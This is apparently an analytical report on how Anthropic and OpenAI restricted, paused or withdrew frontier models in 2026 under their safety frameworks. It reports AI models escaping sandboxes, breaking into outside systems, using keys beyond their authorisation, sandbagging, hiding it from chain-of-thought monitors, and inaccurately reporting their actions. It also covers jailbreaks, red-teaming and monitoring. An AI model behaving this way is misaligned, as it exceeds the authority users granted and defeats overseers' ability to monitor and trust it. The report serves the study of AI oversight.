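It isn't clear that the policy delayed Opus 4. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Anthropic expected to reach ASL-3 soon and had already begun strengthening its safeguards. It also reported that Anthropic, like Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fallen behind its own timelines for its largest models. Technical trouble could explain that delay just as well as safety work could. There is better evidence that the policy changed the product, because Anthropic applied a written rule for the first time and released the model with filters that earlier models lacked. Kaplan told TIME that the rest of the industry might follow if Anthropic could constrain itself without losing money. That gave Anthropic a reason to finish the safeguards on time, and perhaps also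 to conclude that they were adequate.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its fifty partners

The longest restriction on a finished model began on 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that Anthropic declared Claude Mythos Preview too powerful for public release and gave it to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners through a programme called Project Glasswing.

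In internal tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities without human help, including some that had survived decades of review. An early version also escaped from an isolated test environment (a sandbox), gained access to the internet and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success. The partners could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable one.

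Anthropic made this decision alone, and its policy didn't require it because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. The company also didn't publish a standard for ending the restriction. Anthropic thus imposed its strictest limit so far without a rule requiring it, which is a reason not to judge a company's caution only by its policy. But there is also reason not to rely on that caution, since Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking any commitment on cyberattacks.

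Anthropic may have had other motives for restricting the model. Calling a product "too powerful to release" makes it sound impressive, and Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale on 1 June. Serving fifty customers also takes far less computing capacity than serving the whole public. But neither motive explains the test results. In the simulated network attack described earlier, the model also did much better than a competitor that OpenAI itself had classified as needing safeguards.

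### Fable for the public and Mythos for approved users

On 9 June, nine weeks after it announced the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable was available to all users and Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. Limited computing capacity can't easily explain this split, because Anthropic was now serving a version of the model to the public. The two products differed mainly in how much they would help with dangerous tasks.

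The general release lasted three days. On 10 June somebody published a jailbreak for Fable 5 on X. Anthropic reviewed it and found that it produced only minor, already known vulnerabilities. But on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Willison (2026), in *13th June 2026*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the order in effect forced it to disable the models for every customer, and that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in US use of export controls on AI.

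This was the only case of someone outside Anthropic stopping a Claude release, and Anthropic's policy played no part in it. Senior staff went to Washington to negotiate. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

By then Fable 5 had a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocked the jailbreak that led to the order "in over 99% of cases". The timing suggests that the classifier helped end the halt, but the order stated no standard, so there may have been other reasons. Even at a 99% block rate, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic could reduce that chance by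 banning users who keep trying, but the 99% figure covers only one technique, and the next jailbreak might work differently.

That summer, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after two incidents that came to light in late July, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those criteria did not govern when a new model could go on sale.

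Anthropic kept the split when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic decides who qualifies, so it has in effect replaced one release decision with many smaller decisions about users.

### The delays announced on 30 November 2026

Three weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several voluntary measures along with his proposals for legislation. Three of them held something back:

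- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. This pushed back some launches. The company gave no end date.
- It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

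Some press reports confused the pretraining delay with the release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to the public release. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) both report that Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. The possible extension in January also concerns pretraining, so the release pause could end before January or continue long after it.

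Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He didn't publish that standard. He also didn't specify in the statement what share of attacks a classifier must block, how long it must withstand expert testers, or whether the weakness concerned biology, cyberattacks or something else. Without that information, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far the classifiers fell short or, when releases resume, whether they have improved enough.

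Anthropic's recent record makes the shortfall believable. In August the company disclosed the gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. In early October it said its automated search for ways around its weapons filters had met its goal. A better search tends to reveal more weaknesses, so the automated search may have contributed to the November finding, but Amodei didn't make that connection in his statement.

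The policy didn't clearly require any of the three measures, and Amodei presented them as voluntary. A classifier below the ASL-3 level would have been a problem under the policy, but he described a higher standard for more capable models. He also wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay.

It is hard to tell how long the release pause had already lasted, because Amodei called it recent and didn't name the models. Fable 5.2 had gone on general release on 9 November, so the pause presumably began after that date or covered only stronger models. For pretraining, Anthropic gave both an original month and a new one, but it disclosed them at the same time, so the company's account is the only evidence for the original plan.

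The training delay is also only partial. Rojas reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. After training each new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. This gives staff time to find problems before the model can influence its successors, but the company set no standard that the model must meet by the end of the 14 days.

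### What the embedded evaluators can do

Anthropic now has outside evaluators who could check some of these claims. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) commits the company to giving such a team ongoing, employee-like access. The team would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the processes that train them.

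Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic's criteria include expertise in testing frontier models. They also include independence, so evaluators shouldn't hold shares in Anthropic.

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR could therefore publicly disagree with Anthropic about a risk without being able to show readers all of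 its reasons.

A month before the team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

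The point about authority is more serious. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The worry about social ties is also reasonable, although METR has publicly found one of Anthropic's risk arguments inadequate, which suggests that the ties don't prevent it from criticising the company.

Anthropic doesn't need any of the evaluators' approval to release a model, and Amodei presented the November delays as Anthropic's own decisions. The evaluators could still be very useful if they reported which standard the classifiers had missed and whether the new versions met it before general release resumed. Anthropic hasn't promised such a report.

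### Other reasons for the November delays

The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when people who work on AI safety were strongly criticising the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters on the day of its market debut, and a public statement a few days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Rumours about its research on breaking encryption had spread over the weekend before the essay. A delay was a good response to all of this, and it gave Amodei an example to cite in his appeal to lawmakers.

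The announcement doesn't seem to have worried investors, since the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market next opened. One morning's trading can't show the company's motive, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise weakens the assumption that a safety delay must be expensive for the company that announces it.

Anthropic did make some sacrifices, and a company interested only in publicity could have done less. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, Gangwar reports, and built tightly controlled computing clusters to guard its models against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies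 are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz reports.

Anthropic may also have postponed the training run to free chips for customers or other research. There is no direct evidence that it was short of chips for this run, but large projects often start late, and a company can easily describe an ordinary delay as caution afterwards. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

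The release pause will be the hardest measure to check by its results. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. If the next model appears in January or February, the gap between releases will look much like an ordinary one.

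## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Outsiders can follow this case much more closely than Anthropic's, because OpenAI named the model, cited the rule that applied to it, and dated most of its decisions. In November, Anthropic named neither the models it was holding back nor the standard their safeguards had missed. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the highest level of danger in its policy.

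### High and Critical models

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The second version (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

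Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the same standard also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

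In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two tests:

- Equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

For both tests, OpenAI decides the final rating by judging all the evidence, including longer studies by experts. It sets "indicative thresholds" on automated benchmarks but does not base the rating on them alone. It treats benchmark results as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

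For Critical models, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Under a literal reading, OpenAI could end the halt just by writing these down. The rule requiring sufficient safeguards during development goes further, but the 2025 text doesn't say what would be sufficient for Critical models. All its examples of safeguards and evidence are for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

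### How OpenAI decides that safeguards are sufficient

Before a release, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. For each safeguard, staff must choose a way to measure it and a threshold it has to reach. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these thresholds.

To address the risk from malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when someone tries to trick it, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The evidence could include how much effort testers need to get past the refusals, or how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak. The model might also do harm without a malicious user. For this risk, OpenAI can argue that the model is well aligned, that monitors would stop it, or that it has no access to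 anything it could damage. Staff could test the monitors, for example, by training a deliberately hostile model and counting how often the monitors catch it.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision. This person also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse it. The board's powers are a stronger formal check than Anthropic's policy provides, since Anthropic's chief executive usually only has to inform the board, but OpenAI still certifies its own safeguards.

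The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Outsiders would know from the announcement that the standard had dropped. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that. OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra doesn't rely on the exception for rivals.

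### From the first warning to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on it that lacked stricter controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
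| 3 September | Released Astra |

Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident led OpenAI to tighten controls on its research environment before the first worrying results for Astra arrived.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced those results on 7 August, one day after the company decided that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI now required isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began to monitor Astra whenever it acted as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI therefore acted on a suspicion, as its framework requires for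 models that the company forecasts will become Critical.

OpenAI did not stop all development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some portions of the work and would eventually release the model. One could defend this by treating the controls announced on 7 August as the Critical standard that the framework demanded. OpenAI would then have specified the standard as soon as it saw the danger, so the explicit halt never took effect. One could also say that the halt applied only once OpenAI had confirmed the rating, but OpenAI confirmed it in the same announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient. On either reading, the framework constrained OpenAI almost entirely by requiring stricter controls, rather than by ordering a halt to development.

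On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

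It is unclear which concern caused the pause. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident specifically. Two weeks later, it said the pause followed the incident. It gave no start date for the pause, so some or all of the two weeks may have come before 7 August.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. The new controls also kept many projects on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. The monitoring rules include a conditional halt. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

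The run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it probably did not delay the version released six days later. OpenAI said the run resumed once new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not publish the tests it used to check them.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that asks models to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. That score may be too high, because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had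 reported.

The company's experts also gave Astra long assignments against real software. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into a well-protected browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, starting from an ordinary user account, it gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

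External testing gave less clear results. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both of the framework's tests refer to hardened targets, so OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a High rating.

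OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which is evidence against the concern that companies will avoid admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. But by the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had also decided that it could release the model, so the admission had few consequences beyond the delay it had already accepted.

### What the safeguard tests measured

OpenAI's main figure for refusals comes from a set of cyber requests written to trick models into giving forbidden help. According to the system card, Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9 to 64.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

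The comparison is still biased in Astra's favor. OpenAI generated the requests with attacker models that it had told to defeat earlier GPT models, so an earlier model was likely to score low. To limit another source of bias, OpenAI generated half the requests with an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. The 8.5% of requests that got through also matter, because real attackers can keep trying. If someone sent Astra 20 requests drawn at random from this set, the chance of at least one getting through would be 83%.

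OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that scan requests and answers in the released product, so the 83% result doesn't mean that an attacker would succeed that often in practice. The test measures one layer of protection, while the framework's standard concerns all the layers together.

The tests of the combined system are more relevant, but OpenAI published less detail about them. Jailbreaks previously reported by testers no longer got Astra to produce qualifying attacks on ExploitBench. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that did get Astra to help with attacks, and OpenAI added fixes for them. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, before it had finished a new wave of red-teaming. That may be reasonable, since red-teaming never really ends.

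OpenAI also tested whether Astra misbehaves when nobody asks it to. It took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity test and planted easier, off-limits targets in the surrounding infrastructure, creating conditions similar to those of the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the forbidden systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra in none. Astra usually failed without cheating, solving the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts.

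That is a large improvement on the behaviour that had just caused a real incident, but the test covered only two planted services. In a revision on 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and acknowledged that finding no failures did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

A broader simulation did find failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to look for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages.

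Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading only this reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions did better in some tests, and caught every attack when testers ordered Astra to attack the planted targets. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming.

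OpenAI released Astra anyway because its alignment tests had gone well. This argument has the same weakness as Anthropic's case against hidden misalignment: both kinds of evidence can fail together. In the simulation of staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass the alignment tests, and weaker monitoring would make its misbehaviour elsewhere harder to catch.

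OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for any of these results in advance. Its August statements gave no minimum refusal rate or maximum number of attacks on forbidden targets, and neither did the September announcement or system card. OpenAI may have set these limits in its internal Safeguards Report, as the framework requires. It promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it didn't specify the limit. Outsiders can therefore see that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most tests, but can't tell whether it did well enough for a model that is much more dangerous if its safeguards fail.

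### Limits on the released model

OpenAI also relied on restricting access. It gave its most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, and later to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that required writing a working attack to prove a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

GPT-5.6 Sol already had a similar split, at 5% and 90%, so restricted access predates the Critical rating. The rating seems to have made the first group of users smaller and the ordinary product slightly stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

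A newer safeguard was a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour in customers' use of Astra and can pause or end a task. OpenAI had used a similar system internally. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it reacts. For some requests that reach Astra through other companies' software, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the work.

### What outside testers saw before release

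On 7 August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. Several outside groups examined the model before its release. Besides Irregular's work on cyberattacks, SecureBio tested biological abilities and safeguards, and Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in documents and websites could hijack the model. Apollo Research looked for deception, but had only three days. In its tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

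Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards. OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked a request, which makes it easier to find weak points. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which were that it unlock forbidden help and leave the model capable. This is probably the best published evidence that the combined safeguards worked, though OpenAI did not name the organisations or say how much time they had.

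The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside the test in 60 of 499 simulations. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, so it might act differently in a real setting.

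These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's zero on the planted targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra had clearly done better than Sol in OpenAI's test. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher overall rate than the 12% implied by the system card, presumably because the later report covered different scenarios or counted attacks differently. A model can evidently improve on one test of restraint and get worse on another, which is a good reason to let an outsider choose some of the tests.

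The system card includes the 60 attacks, so OpenAI knew about them before it released Astra, but OpenAI did not explain how they affected the decision. AISI had turned off the classifiers that should block such attacks, so its results don't show whether the released product would have allowed them. The system card does not report any test by AISI of the finished cyber safeguards.

The same gap had appeared with GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that after six hours of expert testing, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that worked across many forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final safeguards.

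### AISI's findings in December

Later testing by AISI strongly supported the Critical rating. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), dated 1 December, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had planned and reviewed its security and had not deliberately left any way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor released in November, took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

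In the blog post accompanying the report, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the framework's second test well because the models worked out a complete attack on a hardened network by themselves. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, so a real company's network might be harder to break into.

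AISI again ran the tests with the cyber safeguards off. The December report, which came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, therefore confirms how much harm the safeguards must prevent, but not whether they prevent it. An outside certifier would have needed to know both before the release.

### The rewrite and the preparedness team

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI no longer thought the old rules fitted the systems it was building. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that this was because it had underestimated what the model could do.

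The announcement came 11 days after OpenAI was first unable to rule out a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching that point. It then rated Astra under the 2025 definitions. Because the framework lacked a Critical standard, staff had to develop one while applying it, with a release waiting on the result. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, after a further pause in training that September.

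Reports about OpenAI's preparedness team added to doubts about who was doing this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and that the company described the change as streamlining before a share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

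According to both accounts, senior staff in separate groups were responsible for the different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those groups still amounted to a team. The Safety Advisory Group kept its formal role, and OpenAI's system card records that the group made a recommendation on Astra. But the group relies on reports from other staff, so a reorganisation could weaken the evidence it receives without changing the formal procedure. Nothing published about Astra shows that this happened.

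### How long the condition delayed Astra

The condition almost certainly slowed the work. OpenAI announced the restrictions on 7 August, before it had a late launch to explain, and cited the framework as the reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration of its "plans to delay the release". On 1 September OpenAI said it had delayed parts of both development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

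The length of the delay is much less certain because OpenAI never gave an original release date. Axios described the timing as unclear even when the restrictions began. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first announcement on 7 August, so the Critical rule probably delayed it by less than four weeks. The delay would be the full 27 days only if Astra had otherwise been ready on the day of the announcement, which is unlikely because OpenAI had seen the worrying results only in the previous few days and was still evaluating the model. A delay of one to three weeks seems more plausible, but OpenAI would have to publish its earlier schedule to settle the question.

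The Hugging Face incident also accounts for some of that time, because OpenAI would have had to secure its training systems after the break-in even if Astra had been no more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearest effect of the Critical rule itself was on work inside the company, where from 7 August staff could not use Astra with tools without live monitoring.

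## OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra and its training pause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had first reported this earlier that day and said the launch had been planned for October.

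OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an AI company holding back a frontier model. OpenAI named the model and gave a reason, and what happened can be compared with a planned October launch. Anthropic's later pause on releases had neither a named model nor an original launch date. The October date came from a newspaper, which is weaker evidence than a launch date announced in advance but stronger than a company's account of its own caution months later.

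### Two tests that the model did worse on

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Ray adds that the model tended to go beyond its original instructions without asking for further directions.

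Suppose a user asks the model to book a flight, and the saved payment card has expired. A cautious model stops and asks the user, but a more persistent one searches the user's email, finds the details of a company card, and uses it to book the flight. If it then reports only that the flight is booked, the user doesn't learn about the company card until the bill arrives. The two failings, acting without authorisation and reporting inaccurately, are worse together because the second hides the first.

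Persistence was also a selling point. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. Jain acknowledged that the model had become more persistent and said OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Withdrawing it was therefore probably a loss for OpenAI, although having a new flagship already on sale made it easier to wait.

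Publicity is unconvincing as OpenAI's main motive, because the company confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it and had to admit that its newest model was in some ways less trustworthy than the one customers were already using. The timing may still have helped OpenAI politically, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day.

### Scrapped or delayed

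*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that OpenAI was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, as did the New York Times, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra is better described as scrapped than withdrawn, because OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. The next Astra model to go on sale was GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) compares the new prices with earlier ones, and its list is consistent with this. It includes a GPT-6.1 version of Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, but no Astra model between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

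Customers waiting for a better Astra, though, faced a delay. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the October model, they waited between 17 days (from 31 October) and 47 days (from 1 October). This assumes that OpenAI wouldn't have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway. If it would have, customers missed an intermediate version but got the later one on time.

### Where the bar came from

None of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides a standard for this case. They concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and restraint.

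The framework may still have been involved. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so GPT-6.1 Astra, which came between them, would almost certainly have had the same rating. Poor results on authorisation and honest reporting would have undermined any argument that the model was aligned well enough to release. Jain's bar could therefore have been one of the unpublished thresholds that the framework lets staff set for each safeguard.

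OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with Californian and EU law in mind. It covers catastrophic and systemic risks, including some risks inside the company from models that get around oversight. It is a less likely source, because a model can fail to mention an obstacle in a coding task without putting thousands of lives at risk.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra comes closest among the company's public statements to defining adequate safeguards. It mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that staff can't use a model until it has been through the evaluation. The overview gives no pass mark, so the bar appears to have been internal, and OpenAI applied it itself. The Associated Press attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained the decision in public, but it isn't clear whether she,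 the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive made it.

Jain explained the decision by comparing the model with its predecessor, which suggests the standard was that a new model must not be worse than the last one. Such a rule is easy to apply and needs no estimate of risk, but it can be very strict. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. If OpenAI used that test again, a single violation would have made GPT-6.1 Astra worse than its predecessor, though still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

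Chance complicates such a rule. A model that oversteps in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a violation. A successor with the same rate could commit one violation in 100 attempts and look worse. OpenAI's staff would need to run enough attempts to distinguish a real increase in violations from chance, and outsiders would need the numbers to check that staff had run enough.

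### How GPT-6.2 Astra compared

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card's main findings. On most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving long tasks, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

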